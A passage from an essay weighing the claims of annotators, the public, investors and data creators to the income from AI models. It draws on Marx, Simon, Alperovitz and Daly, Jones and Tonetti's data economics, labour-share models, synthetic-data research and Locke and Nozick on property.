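I think most people would accept this where both sides understood the deal and could easily have refused it.

 The replies on behalf of annotators mostly argue that one of these conditions was missing.

Many annotators have little power to refuse. Wilson and colleagues cite a 67 per cent unemployment rate among young Kenyans, and argue that layers of subcontractors make it hard to hold anyone responsible for conditions. In their survey, respondents who saw more graphic content did not earn more, even allowing for their hours and experience. Economists normally expect an unpleasant job to pay more than a pleasant one that needs the same skills, since otherwise people would choose the pleasant one. A survey this small could miss a modest difference, but the result is what one would expect if people took whatever work they could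 get.

Defenders of the wage can answer that a badly paid job may still be the best one available, and that workers would be worse off if the developer left. This is often true, but it doesn't settle what the wage should be. If a worker would accept anything above $1 an hour and the work is worth $20 an hour to the developer, the worker would agree to either $1.15 or $15, and both sides would gain at either wage.

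Weak bargaining power is a better argument for higher wages than for a share of the profits. Somebody living on $250 a month might sensibly prefer cash to stock that could become worthless. But engineers, who could choose almost any terms, took much of their pay in stock, so it is hard to believe that annotators with the same power would all have settled for an hourly rate.

Another reply is that annotators may not know what they are agreeing to. An accountant might take a job checking tax answers without learning which company wants them, or that the product will compete for the accountant's own clients. Mercor's advertisements, for example, left out the laboratory's name. Such silence is common in business, and a buyer doesn't usually have to explain its plans to a seller. A false statement is much more serious, because the worker then agreed to a different job from the one they did. How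 often this happens is unclear, but where it does, the worker has a good claim to what they would have charged had they known the truth, which might be much more for some people and no more for others.

The last reply is that annotators are paid by the hour for work that may be used for years. The accountant's corrections shape every later answer about home offices and may influence newer models trained on the old one's output. But builders are also paid once for houses that stand for a century, and buyers usually pay more for things they expect to last. Actors and screenwriters receive further payments when a film is shown again because their unions negotiated those payments. Annotators can cite the lasting value of their work as a reason to ask for similar payments, but that value does not show that they are owed more than they agreed to, unless they had no real chance to ask or could not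 have foreseen how the work would be used.

The objection is therefore much stronger against engineers than against the Kenyan workers. Engineers knew what they were building, had other offers and often received a share of the company, so they have little ground for asking for more. Expert annotators fall in between. An accountant with a full practice who takes on some checking at $150 an hour is treated fairly by most standards, but one who lost a job last month and accepts $24 an hour may have had little more choice than somebody in Nairobi.

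Paying annotators a share would at least be practical, because the platforms that hire them need to know who they are and what work they did. Nobody has that information for most web pages. If Anthropic had set aside stock equal to 1% of its employees' holdings for 10,000 annotators (an invented number), each annotator's share would have been worth about $232,000 at the offering price.

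## The claim of society as a whole

A claim on behalf of the whole public does not depend on a record of who wrote what. The accountant who explained the home-office rule in 2014 relied on a tax code, decades of court opinions, arithmetic and the English language. Nobody could list all the people who created these, and most of them are dead. Defenders of a public claim think this inheritance accounts for most of the value of a model's output. Since no living person created the inheritance, they conclude that everybody should share in what the output earns.

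### Marx and the general intellect

Karl Marx set out an early version of this idea in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858. In the part editors now call *The Fragment on Machines*, he argues that a hand tool depends on the worker's skill, whereas in a mechanised factory much of the skill is in the machine, and the worker mostly watches it and prevents stoppages. The machine works because its designers applied mechanics and chemistry, which the factory owner did not pay anyone to discover. Marx wrote that capital takes society's general progress "free of charge".

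Marx called this shared knowledge the "general intellect". He thought the spread of machinery showed how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production". Output then depends less on how long any one person works, and it becomes hard to say who made what. He quotes the socialist Thomas Hodgskin on the division of labour: "There is nothing on which the labourer can seize: this is my produce". Someone who once answered tax questions on a forum would have the same trouble identifying their part in ChatGPT's reply to the illustrator.

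The passage supports an AI dividend less than its popularity suggests. Marx expected the growing role of knowledge to undermine capitalism, and he wanted workers to take over production and work shorter hours, not to collect a share from the owners. He also seems to have changed his mind. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli points out in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* that the term "general intellect" appears only once in the notebooks and that Marx did not repeat the prediction in *Capital*, where new knowledge helps owners get more out of their workers. But Marx's remark that machinery stays useful when it stops being capital applies well to AI, since a model would answer tax questions just as well if the public owned it.

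Pasquinelli applied these ideas to AI in his book *The Eye of the Master*, whose last chapter he also published as *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023). He starts from the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage's theory that managers first divide a job into simple steps, and engineers then build a machine that copies the steps. In Pasquinelli's view, machine learning extends this process from factory tasks to almost anything people do in a regular way. He calls large models the closest approximation yet to a mechanised general intellect, because developers build them from "cultural heritage, collective knowledge, and social data".

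Babbage's theory fits some AI training very well, such as Mercor's project to turn real tax work into training data. The theory fits web pages less well, since no manager divided the writing of the web into tasks. Pasquinelli answers, correctly, that a model learns culture and job tasks by the same statistical process, but this does not show that forum members and accountants have the same claim to payment. He doesn't argue for a dividend anyway. He wants to change the wage system and the property rights behind the technology, and a dividend would leave both in place.

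### How much of our income is inherited

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon tried to estimate how much of a person's income comes from society. In *UBI and the Flat Tax* (2000), he compared incomes in the richest and poorest countries and attributed most of the gap to social capital, by which he meant stored knowledge, especially about how to run organisations and governments, and access to useful relationships. If an American earns $50,000 and someone who works just as hard in a very poor country earns $5,000, then on this reasoning $45,000 of the American's income, or 90 per cent, comes from membership of a rich society.

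Simon therefore thought a flat income tax of 90 per cent could be defended, because it would return the money to "its real owners". He suggested 70 per cent would be enough. Half of the revenue would pay for existing government programmes, and the rest would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. The American in the example would keep $15,000 of salary, three times what they had earned by Simon's method, and receive the $8,000 as well.

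The political economist Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly made a longer case in *Unjust Deserts* (2008), comparing periods instead of countries. People today work no harder and are no more intelligent than people in 1870, but output per hour has risen about fifteenfold. If an hour of work produced $4 of goods then and produces $60 now, the extra $56 is 93 per cent of the total. Alperovitz and Daly attribute most of that increase to accumulated knowledge.

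They also relied on the economist Robert Solow, who divided growth in output per hour into a part due to extra machinery and a remainder. If capital receives a third of income, for instance, and machinery per hour of work grows by 0.75 per cent a year, the extra machinery accounts for about 0.25 percentage points of growth. If output per hour grows by 2 per cent, the remainder is 1.75 points, or 87.5 per cent of the growth. Solow put the remainder at nearly 90 per cent of growth in the United States between 1909 and 1949, as Alperovitz and Daly report in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from their book.

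None of these numbers shows that the public is owed nine-tenths of income. Solow's remainder includes everything he did not measure, such as better schooling. More basically, the percentages can't be shares of the same total, because output might fall by 93 per cent without inherited knowledge but would fall by 100 per cent if everybody stopped working. The figures are good evidence that people depend heavily on what earlier generations learned, but they are not a basis for dividing income between that inheritance and the people who use it.

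Alperovitz and Daly answer that individuals are replaceable and the knowledge is not. In an interview with James Lardner, also titled *Unjust Deserts*, they point out that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. If Bill Gates had never been born, a competitor would have sold us similar software. The same is plausible for AI. The astronomer P. K. G. Williams observes in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) that rival AI companies train on the same public collections of text, and if OpenAI had never existed, the illustrator could probably have asked another company's chatbot. But this only shows that no single engineer or company is essential, and engineers as a group are as hard to replace as the knowledge they use.

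### The argument step by step

Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's output depends heavily on language, knowledge and institutions that people built up over many generations.
2. No living person or company created more than a tiny part of this inheritance.
3. People deserve income only for what they themselves add.
4. Whoever receives the income that comes from the inheritance has therefore not earned it.
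5. Unearned income of this kind belongs to all members of society equally.
6. Developers and their investors receive much of the income that AI draws from the inheritance.
7. They therefore owe the public a share.

Data creators can accept the first step, but the rest of the argument weakens their claim. If the accountant's blog post mostly restated what legislators and judges had written, the accountant added little to it and has a weak claim. The same goes for annotators and engineers, who also learned most of what they know from others. A dividend based on this argument would pay everyone the same amount. The argument also counts contributions that copyright does not cover, such as grammar, scientific laws and publicly funded IRS guidance.

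The public's claim to a return on its taxes is separate and simpler. If a government grant paid for research that a developer used, taxpayers can ask for a return much as an investor would, whether or not anybody owns the inheritance.

The most doubtful step is from "nobody earned this" to "everybody owns it". According to a review in Dollars & Sense, Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly's *Unjust Deserts* took this step from John Stuart Mill and others, who judged that economic rent should belong to society. The philosopher Elaine Sternberg rejects the book's redistributive conclusion in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice* (2010). The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whose case for a basic income prompted Simon's essay, defends such redistribution on the ground that opportunities are a matter of luck. Someone born in Ohio did nothing to deserve better opportunities than someone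 born in Nairobi. Van Parijs therefore sees a tax on a high salary as a fee for using a lucky opportunity, and thinks each person is entitled to a share simply as a member of the community.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The economist Anthony de Jasay mocked this kind of reasoning in *Your Dog Owns Your House*. A dog that keeps burglars away adds to the value of a house. So do the fire brigade, the builder, the brick factory and the workers who built the factory's kiln. If each contribution creates a stake, the chain goes back to Christopher Columbus, and everyone owns part of everything. A bakery would owe the public for bookkeeping and the discovery of yeast, just as OpenAI would owe it for the web.

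De Jasay adds that everyone in the chain has already been rewarded, whether in money, affection or the satisfaction of doing their duty, so paying them again would be double counting. In his reply to Simon, *Property and its Enemies*, he concludes that the inheritance is a by-product of all these actions and belongs to nobody. This is a strong objection to a claim on behalf of past contributors, but it works less well against Simon and Van Parijs, who don't propose to pay the dead or their heirs. They ask who should receive gains that no living person earned. If the inheritance belongs to nobody, it doesn't belong to the developers either, so de Jasay needs his separate view about voluntary exchange to explain why they may keep what they make from it.

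Alperovitz and Daly would accept that the bakery uses the inheritance too. They wrote long before ChatGPT, and their proposals included an annual 2 per cent tax on the wealth of the richest 5 per cent of American households, whatever its source. The objection is therefore most awkward for people who want AI developers, but not bakeries, to pay something extra, because they have to show that AI is different.

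AI is different partly because a model depends so directly on other people's work. Its developer copies text in order to sell text, whereas a baker who follows a recipe sells bread. Williams notes that a film about Sherlock Holmes also exploits common culture, but that only AI does this on an "industrial scale", with no way to ask everyone's permission. Still, dependence on shared knowledge is not enough to create a debt to the public. An accountancy firm sells little except what its staff learned from the tax code and other people's explanations of it, and hardly anyone thinks it owes the public a special payment.

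The gains from AI are also unusually concentrated. Thousands of accountancy firms sell knowledge of the tax code, and competition between them passes much of the benefit to their clients. In AI, a few companies could collect a large part of the income. Williams contrasts the trillions of dollars in revenue they hope for with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which is 0.15 per cent of one trillion. Such concentration is a good reason to tax very large fortunes, but the same argument applies equally to fortunes made from oil or supermarkets. The argument would also be much weaker if competition pushed the price of chatbots down to their cost.

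Displacement is probably the best reason to single out AI. ChatGPT may take clients from the accountants whose explanations it learned from, whereas bakeries don't usually put cookbook writers out of work. Marx described something similar in factories, where engineers built machines that copied a worker's movements and made the worker's skill less valuable. But displacement only supports payments to people who lose work, which excludes a retired dentist with a good pension.

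Jay Chaudhary, in Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), tries to close this gap by predicting that AI will leave too few jobs for everyone. If that happens, paying everyone may be simpler than working out who lost what. Chaudhary also argues that once AI systems improve themselves, no person or company can justly own the wealth they create, so the public should share it as Alaskans share oil money. This is almost the reverse of the argument from inheritance, because it relies on how little people will have contributed.

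Unlike a bakery, an AI developer depends on shared text, concentrates wealth and displaces its own sources, all at the same time. Together, these differences make a reasonable case for asking more of AI developers, although the extent of the concentration and displacement is still uncertain.

### Whether anybody loses

One person's use of knowledge leaves no less of it for others, so it is not obvious what the public has lost. The accountant's blog post was still there after OpenAI trained on it. Williams compares AI training with the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners fenced off fields and villagers lost their grazing, but he concedes that, in a limited view, AI leaves the existing commons untouched.

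One reply is that people can be entitled to part of a gain without having suffered a loss. Suppose two sisters jointly inherit a secret recipe and one of them makes a fortune from it. The other can still use the recipe, but she may fairly ask for some of the money. Her claim depends on their owning the recipe together, though, and de Jasay disputes that the public owns its inheritance in this way. So the public's claim can survive the fact that knowledge is non-rival, but it can't rest on theft alone.

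AI does leave some people worse off, including accountants with fewer clients and volunteers who maintain shared resources. Williams describes open-source programmers struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written contributions, and reports that Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions made with language models. AI also adds to common knowledge, as Williams acknowledges in mathematics. Funding the people who maintain these projects would address the damage more directly than an equal payment to everyone.

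The public may also be getting a large return already. The illustrator in the earlier example kept almost all of the AI surplus from her tax answer. If most users do nearly as well, cheap answers already give the public much of what its inheritance earns through AI. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that developers owe the public access. They point out that patents and copyrights expire, which suggests that the law already treats knowledge as something that should return to the public, and they compare AI to a public library. They fear that shortages of energy and network capacity will lead companies to restrict access. However, access to a chatbot does little to compensate people who have lost their jobs to AI.

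### Which society

Most proposals to share AI wealth would pay the citizens of one country. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a public stake in AI companies that would pay dividends to Americans. But people all over the world wrote the web pages used to train models, and inherited knowledge such as arithmetic belongs to no single country. The comparison with Alaska fails in this respect, because Alaska's dividends come from oil located in the state.

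The amount each person would receive depends heavily on who counts as a claimant. A fund that paid out $100 billion a year would give about $290 to each of 340 million Americans, or about $12 to each of the world's 8.2 billion people. For a Kenyan data worker on $250 a month, $12 is roughly a day's pay. Equal Right, in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, calls for a global fund. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) also denies that the country taxing an AI company has the only legitimate claim on its profits.

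Simon left justice between nations aside, but his method partly supports national claims. Much of what poor countries lack, such as well-run organisations and governments, is harder to copy than published knowledge. If published knowledge explained the gap between rich and poor countries, poor countries could close much of it by reading. American courts, universities and financial markets helped OpenAI to succeed, so Americans can reasonably claim a return on those institutions, but this argument doesn't entitle them to the return on the whole world's writing.

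A government may still have to collect the money, since no world authority can tax OpenAI, but that doesn't settle who should receive it. Simon noted that rich countries can help poor ones cheaply by exporting knowledge instead of goods. A model's weights are also cheap to copy, so a developer could share them with the whole world for little more than it costs to share them with one country. But not everyone would benefit equally. Researchers at the United Nations University warn in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that what helps the public in one country may not help it in another. A free model that can explain the American home-office deduction in detail is of little use to a freelancer in Nairobi with a question about Kenyan tax.

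## The view that the model is capital and its output a return on investment

Copying a model's weights costs little, but somebody first has to pay for the training without knowing whether anyone will buy the result. Defenders of capital base their case on this financial risk. They see a model as a machine the developer made from things it bought and things anyone could use for free. On this view, the developer pays its staff and suppliers out of what customers spend on the output, and the rest is a return to its investors.

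### Bought inputs and free ones

Every machine contains past labour, but economists still count it as capital. The people who built a bakery's oven were paid out of its price, while the heirs of the physicists who worked out how heat moves get nothing, because that knowledge is free to use, and hardly anyone objects to this arrangement.

Defenders of capital would treat ChatGPT the same way. OpenAI paid for its engineers and computers, and the accountant who explained the home-office rule in 2014 put the post online for anyone to read.

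The argument's weak point is the word "free". Copyright law automatically protects ordinary web text against reuse, as Kandpal and Raffel note, whereas nobody owns the physics of heat. Publishing a page for people to read does not obviously permit every other use of it. Defenders of the capital view therefore need to explain why training requires no permission, and usually answer that models learn general patterns, much as readers do.

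Kandpal and Raffel favour paying data creators, but they give a good example of the opposing view. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make an employer's products much faster, and gets a promotion, but owes the blogger nothing. The same is true even if the reader competes with the writer. An accountancy student who learned from the 2014 post could open an office next door and take the author's clients without owing the author anything.

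The comparison suits the home-office rule, which nobody owns and which a model can learn from thousands of pages. It is less convincing for passages that a model reproduces word for word. It also leaves out scale. The student needs years of training and can serve perhaps a few hundred clients, while ChatGPT can answer a great many people at once. People may be happy to let others read their work for free partly because no single reader can do their business much harm. Developers don't always accept the comparison either, since they object when competitors train on their models' answers.

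### What investors risk

Defenders of capital also point out that investors can lose everything they put in. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the sums. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's amended stock-market filing that its revenue in the three months to September 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, while its operating expenses were $17.5 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It mainly blamed expensive computing power bought under short-term contracts, though the expenses also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

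The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lent $1 million and can now exchange the loan for shares worth $3 million, Anthropic records a $2 million loss because it owes something more valuable, while the investor is $2 million richer. Dina (2026) reports in *We must pay Google the difference* that an accounting charge also made up $34 billion of the company's $42 billion loss in 2025.

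These headline losses are therefore poor evidence of what investors have given up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's main risk is its spending commitments, which Nolan puts at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue may keep growing fast, but if customers moved to a cheaper model, Anthropic would still owe much of the money. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters.

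Risk justifies a high return for the companies that succeed. If a $10 billion investment has a one in four chance of success, investors break even on average only if it pays back $40 billion when it succeeds. Someone who looked only at a successful company might mistake its $30 billion profit for economic rent. But if the company paid back $100 billion, much of the extra $60 billion probably would be rent, because investors would have put in the money for less.

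People other than investors also have something to lose. The accountant may lose clients if the model succeeds, and never agreed to take that risk. Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, gives such people some recognition. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct and with a stated public purpose. This doesn't guarantee the accountant any money, but it goes beyond the idea that a company owes people only the wages and prices it has agreed to pay.

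### Why wide use of data is efficient

A separate argument for treating data as a free input is that using it more widely makes people better off. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from data being non-rival. They treat data as a factor of production, like labour, and a trained program as an idea, a set of instructions that companies use data to produce.

In a simple version of their model, a company's output is

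Y = D^η × L

where D is the data it can use, L is its labour and η measures how much data matters. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06 in their main example, so doubling a company's data raises its output by about 4 per cent. This looks small, but sharing can multiply data many times over. Suppose 100 companies each have one equally useful unit of data. If they keep it to themselves, each has one unit. If they all share, each has 100, and each produces about 32 per cent more with the same workers. Nobody has had to collect anything new.

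Companies that own data have a reason not to share it. A carmaker that sells its driving records earns some money but helps rivals build a better car and perhaps take the carmaker's place. In the main example, companies use all of their own data, which is more than their customers would like, and let others use only 13 per cent of it. The best policy would let others use 56 per cent rather than all of it, because people also value their privacy.

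Jones and Tonetti then suppose that consumers own the data about their behaviour. A driver doesn't much care whether one carmaker loses business to another, so the driver sells to every company that pays enough to make up for the lost privacy. Other companies use 49 per cent of the data, close to the ideal. Welfare, which here combines consumption and privacy, reaches 99.5 per cent of the best possible level, compared with 92.5 per cent when companies own the data and 39.6 per cent when the government bans sales.

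Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration, not a measurement of the American economy. They chose η partly by guessing that data accounts for no more than about 5 per cent of national income. They also assume that consumers can't promise to sell their data to only one company. If consumers could, a large company might pay them for exclusive rights, which would bring the hoarding back. The CGO's *is data nonrivalrous* adds that the conclusions depend on how the two economists define data and rivalry. The definitions matter for text because an accountant's explanation of a tax rule is both training data for OpenAI and instructions for a freelancer.

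If consumers owned their data, the payments for it would not necessarily make them much richer. In a column for general readers, *consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti accept that drivers would pay more for their Teslas, and suggest that data fees could make up the difference. The illustrator might pay OpenAI $23 a month instead of $20 and earn $3 by selling her conversations to several developers. She would gain mainly from better products, which more companies could build using her conversations.

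For public web pages, the argument mostly supports the developers. Many companies already train on the same pages, and charging for them would probably reduce that use. But the data in Jones and Tonetti's model is a by-product of consumption, so the model leaves out any need to pay people for creating it. This omission matters much more for novels than for clicks.

The same reasoning applies to developers' own assets, which is awkward for them. ChatGPT conversations, accountants' paid corrections and a model's weights are also non-rival, and people would benefit if more companies could use them. Developers have a good answer, which is that nobody would pay to train a model if competitors could copy it for free, but novelists can make the same argument to developers about writing books.

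### What happens to labour's share

How much it matters who owns AI depends on capital's share of total income. In rich countries, capital has historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of total income, and labour has received the rest as wages.

Economists often assume that each factor earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, an idea they associate with John Bates Clark. In a standard model with only capital K and labour L, this gives

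capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where c is a constant. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace workers with machines. Suppose total income is 100, labour gets 60 of it, and the amount of capital then quadruples while the number of workers stays the same. The table gives the results, rounded, for three values of σ.

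| σ | Total income | Wages | Capital income | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 143 | 122 | 20 | 86% |
| 1 | 174 | 104 | 70 | 60% |
| 2 | 196 | 84 | 112 | 43% |

When σ is 0.5, machines are of little use without workers. A bakery that quadruples its ovens but hires no more bakers gains little, so ovens become cheap and bakers' wages rise. The owners of capital have four times as much of it but earn half as much in total. When σ is 2, an extra machine can do much of a worker's job, so capital keeps its value as it accumulates. Wages still rise by 40 per cent, but labour's share of income falls.

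Most historical evidence puts σ below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. The economist Brian Albrecht agrees in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below 1. By these estimates, AI would benefit workers if it were just more capital of the usual kind.

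But these estimates come from machines that needed people to run them. Trammell expects σ to rise once AI and robots can do everything workers do. In the extreme case, an AI system is a perfect substitute for a person. If there are L workers and A equally capable AI workers, and other kinds of capital don't matter, labour's share is

L ÷ (L + A)

Labour gets half of all income when there is one AI worker for every person, a tenth when there are nine, and 1 per cent when there are 99. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several lines of research on this scenario and concludes that fully automating production would lower labour's share and dramatically speed up growth.

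According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), labour's share of income collapses only if machines can eventually do all jobs. Jones and Tonetti model each task as something that either people or machines can do, but treat the tasks as complements. If ChatGPT prepares tax returns for almost nothing but a person still has to represent clients in disputes with the IRS, most of the client's bill will eventually pay for the person's work. New kinds of work could also support labour's share. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), it settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks for people appear and about 60 per cent if new tasks balance the automated ones.

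Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI from other capital, such as buildings. In its model, more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and AI is above 1, but it lowers wages only when σ is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise, but the income of AI's owners rises faster.

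People might also keep wanting some things because a person made or did them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how powerful even a weak preference of this kind could be. He measures a consumer's satisfaction as

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

so machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one. If L stays at 1, labour gets about 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, whereas concerts by human musicians remain scarce.

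Trammell still doubts that this will preserve labour's share. Natural beaches and patented goods would also stay scarce, and their owners would take some of the spending. Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people would not watch a dull film even if it were free, and they may likewise skip concerts if machines provide something far better. Americans now spend only 1.1 per cent of national income on arts, entertainment and recreation. These doubts are reasonable, but they concern tastes in a world nobody has seen, so the result is very uncertain.

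Changes over the next few years could be much smaller. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

These equations show why it matters whether data is labelled labour or capital, but not who deserves the income. Suppose a developer earns $100 from tax answers and pays $30 of it in wages and $10 to the people who wrote about tax. Labour's share is 40 per cent if the writers' data counts as labour and 30 per cent if it counts as capital they own, but the writers get $10 either way. If AI becomes a close substitute for workers, though, most income will go to owners, and a writer with a lasting stake in a model will be much better off than one who received a single payment.

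### Whether models still need new human work

The capital view is easier to defend if the human work behind a model is finished. An oven doesn't need its builders once it is in the bakery, but developers keep training new models and may need people to keep writing text to train them on.

Kandpal and Raffel's estimate shows how much human writing went into existing models. Even if writers had worked at typing speed and been paid $3.85 an hour, the data for GPT-4 would have cost 300 times as much as its training run, and the data for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, 6,000 times as much. On the same assumptions, a novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* $85,560, although its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing.

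The same method gives a rough figure for GPT-6 Astra. Ten trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words, which would take about 4.2 billion hours to type and cost $16 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Kandpal and Raffel found that for three of the ten companies they examined, the data would have cost more than a year's revenue. The largest developers have since grown enough to afford $16 billion, but not the roughly $6 trillion that the data would cost at the *Britannica* rate.

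Defenders of the capital view can reply that a high replacement cost does not create a debt. Replacing sunlight with lamps would be very expensive, but nobody owes anything for sunlight. The comparison is imperfect because the web, unlike sunlight, took people billions of hours to produce. Still, replacement cost only sets an upper limit on what a developer would pay, and that limit falls if machines can produce the text more cheaply.

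Models now produce some training data. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied synthetic rewrites, which a model makes by turning a web page into, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. They trained models on different mixtures of original pages and rewrites, and included the computing needed to make the rewrites in the total computing used. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10 per cent in the smallest training runs to 32 per cent in the largest.

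Roberts and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture with 32 per cent rewrites could outperform the model that wrote them. It predicted unseen text better on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the computing. For mathematics and code, the best mixture eventually contained only rewrites, probably because the rewriting model had learned from better mathematics and code than the web pages contained. If so, part of the benefit came indirectly from other people's work.

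In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to five billion tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards. They trained a model on this text, taught it to rewrite text using 1,000 examples from a stronger model, and had it rewrite its own training data. New models of the same size then learned more from the best mixture of originals and rewrites than from any number of passes over the originals alone. With the most computing, the best mixture for the largest of these models was 71 per cent rewrites.

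This is strong evidence that developers can get much more out of each page a person has written, but weaker evidence that they can do without people, because every rewrite started from an existing document. Roberts and colleagues kept only pages from before 2023, to reduce the amount of machine-written text in the originals. They found that rewriting helped less with a different collection of web pages. If a model turns the accountant's 2014 post into a tutorial, the tutorial still contains the accountant's work, but that work is even harder to trace, and the developer has less reason to pay for another post like the original.

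Practice on tasks that can be checked automatically is another way to reduce the need for human writing. Olmo 3 got better at mathematics by practising the same problems for longer. But its score on a test of general chat fell, perhaps because it is harder to check automatically whether a reply would, for example, reassure an anxious client. Developers also still pay annotators for their judgement.

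Developers hope to automate more of the engineers' work too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If it succeeds, engineers may lose some of the bargaining power that made them rich, and the capital view will describe AI companies better than it does now.

People will probably remain most useful for reporting things that a model cannot work out from what it already has. No amount of practice on old tax returns will reveal that Congress changed the home-office rule last week. A model can read the new law, which taxpayers have already paid for, so it may not need an accountant's summary. But it can't learn how IRS examiners treat a spare room with a sofa bed unless someone who has been through an audit describes what happened.

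People used to post such experiences publicly, including on sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other fix their code. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead may explain the problem just as fully and report which fix worked, but the conversation goes only to OpenAI. People would then still be supplying new knowledge, but one company would own it and, as Jones and Tonetti's model predicts, would have good reason to keep it from competitors.

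## Whether contributing creates a right to payment

A programmer who tells ChatGPT which fix worked may help somebody else get a better answer next year, but that alone doesn't mean OpenAI owes the programmer money. The claim also needs a moral principle under which helping to produce something entitles a person to a share of it. Philosophers and economists have offered several, but most of them were thinking of land, factories or neighbours, so their principles fit training data unevenly.

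### Locke and mixed labour

John Locke argues in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that people own themselves and therefore their labour. In his view, God gave the earth to everyone in common, but a person who gathers acorns under an oak has joined some of their labour to them, so nobody else has a right to those acorns, provided the gatherer leaves "enough, and as good" for others.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues in *AI Art is Theft* (2024) that artists come to own what they make by working with language, stories and techniques that nobody owns. Goetze compares a developer who trains a model on artists' pictures to a baker who steals a farmer's grain to make a cake. The baker does real work but gains no right to the cake. Goetze offers this as a moral argument, since American copyright law does not reward effort alone.

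Locke's text partly supports both sides. He condemns a man who meddles with land that someone else has already improved, because the man wants "the benefit of another's Pains, which he had no right to". Data creators make nearly the same complaint. But Locke also thinks that a man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because a whole river remains. Training leaves even more behind, because using a text does not use it up.

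Locke does not think that everyone who helps to make a thing owns part of it. He traces a loaf of bread back to the people who broke in the oxen, mined the iron and cut the timber for the oven to show that labour creates most of the bread's value, but he never suggests that the miners own any bread. Locke also counts the turf his servant cuts as his own property, so his theory gives annotators little beyond their wage.

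Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks why mixing your labour with something should make you its owner. If you pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, you lose the juice and don't come to own the sea. The accountant's 2,000-word post is less than a billionth of GPT-6 Astra's training text, so a claim to own part of the model looks a lot like a claim to the sea. Nozick also asks why labour should earn the whole object instead of just the value it adds. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues similarly that users' labour could at most give them a right to their prompts and their own later changes, not to the whole picture.

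However, the person in Nozick's example pours out the juice on purpose. Suppose instead that a restaurant took the can from somebody's kitchen and stirred it into a thousand bowls of soup. The owner of the can wouldn't own the soup, but the restaurant would owe them for the juice. Nozick's example is therefore a better reply to people who claim part of the model than to people who want payment for what went into it. Any payment OpenAI owes would be harder to calculate than the restaurant's, because OpenAI copied people's work and they still have the originals.

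Goetze recognises this difficulty. Artists constantly learn from each other's work, so if using it without permission is theft, nearly all art is theft. Part of Goetze's answer is that image generators work at such speed and scale that they leave artists too few chances to earn a living. This extends the "enough, and as good" condition from materials to customers. Nozick explicitly refuses to extend it that way, since his version doesn't protect a seller from a new competitor. Goetze turns to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that unequal opportunities and incomes are just only if they benefit the worst off. That argument may be good, but it no longer depends on anybody's labour. It would protect an illustrator who had never put a drawing online just as much as one whose drawings trained the model.

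### Clark and what each person adds

In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), John Bates Clark used the idea that each factor of production earns what it adds as a moral answer to the charge that employers rob their workers. If a bakery's tenth worker adds $150 of bread a day, rival bakeries will bid for that worker until the wage is close to $150, and on Clark's view the worker then has no grounds for complaint.

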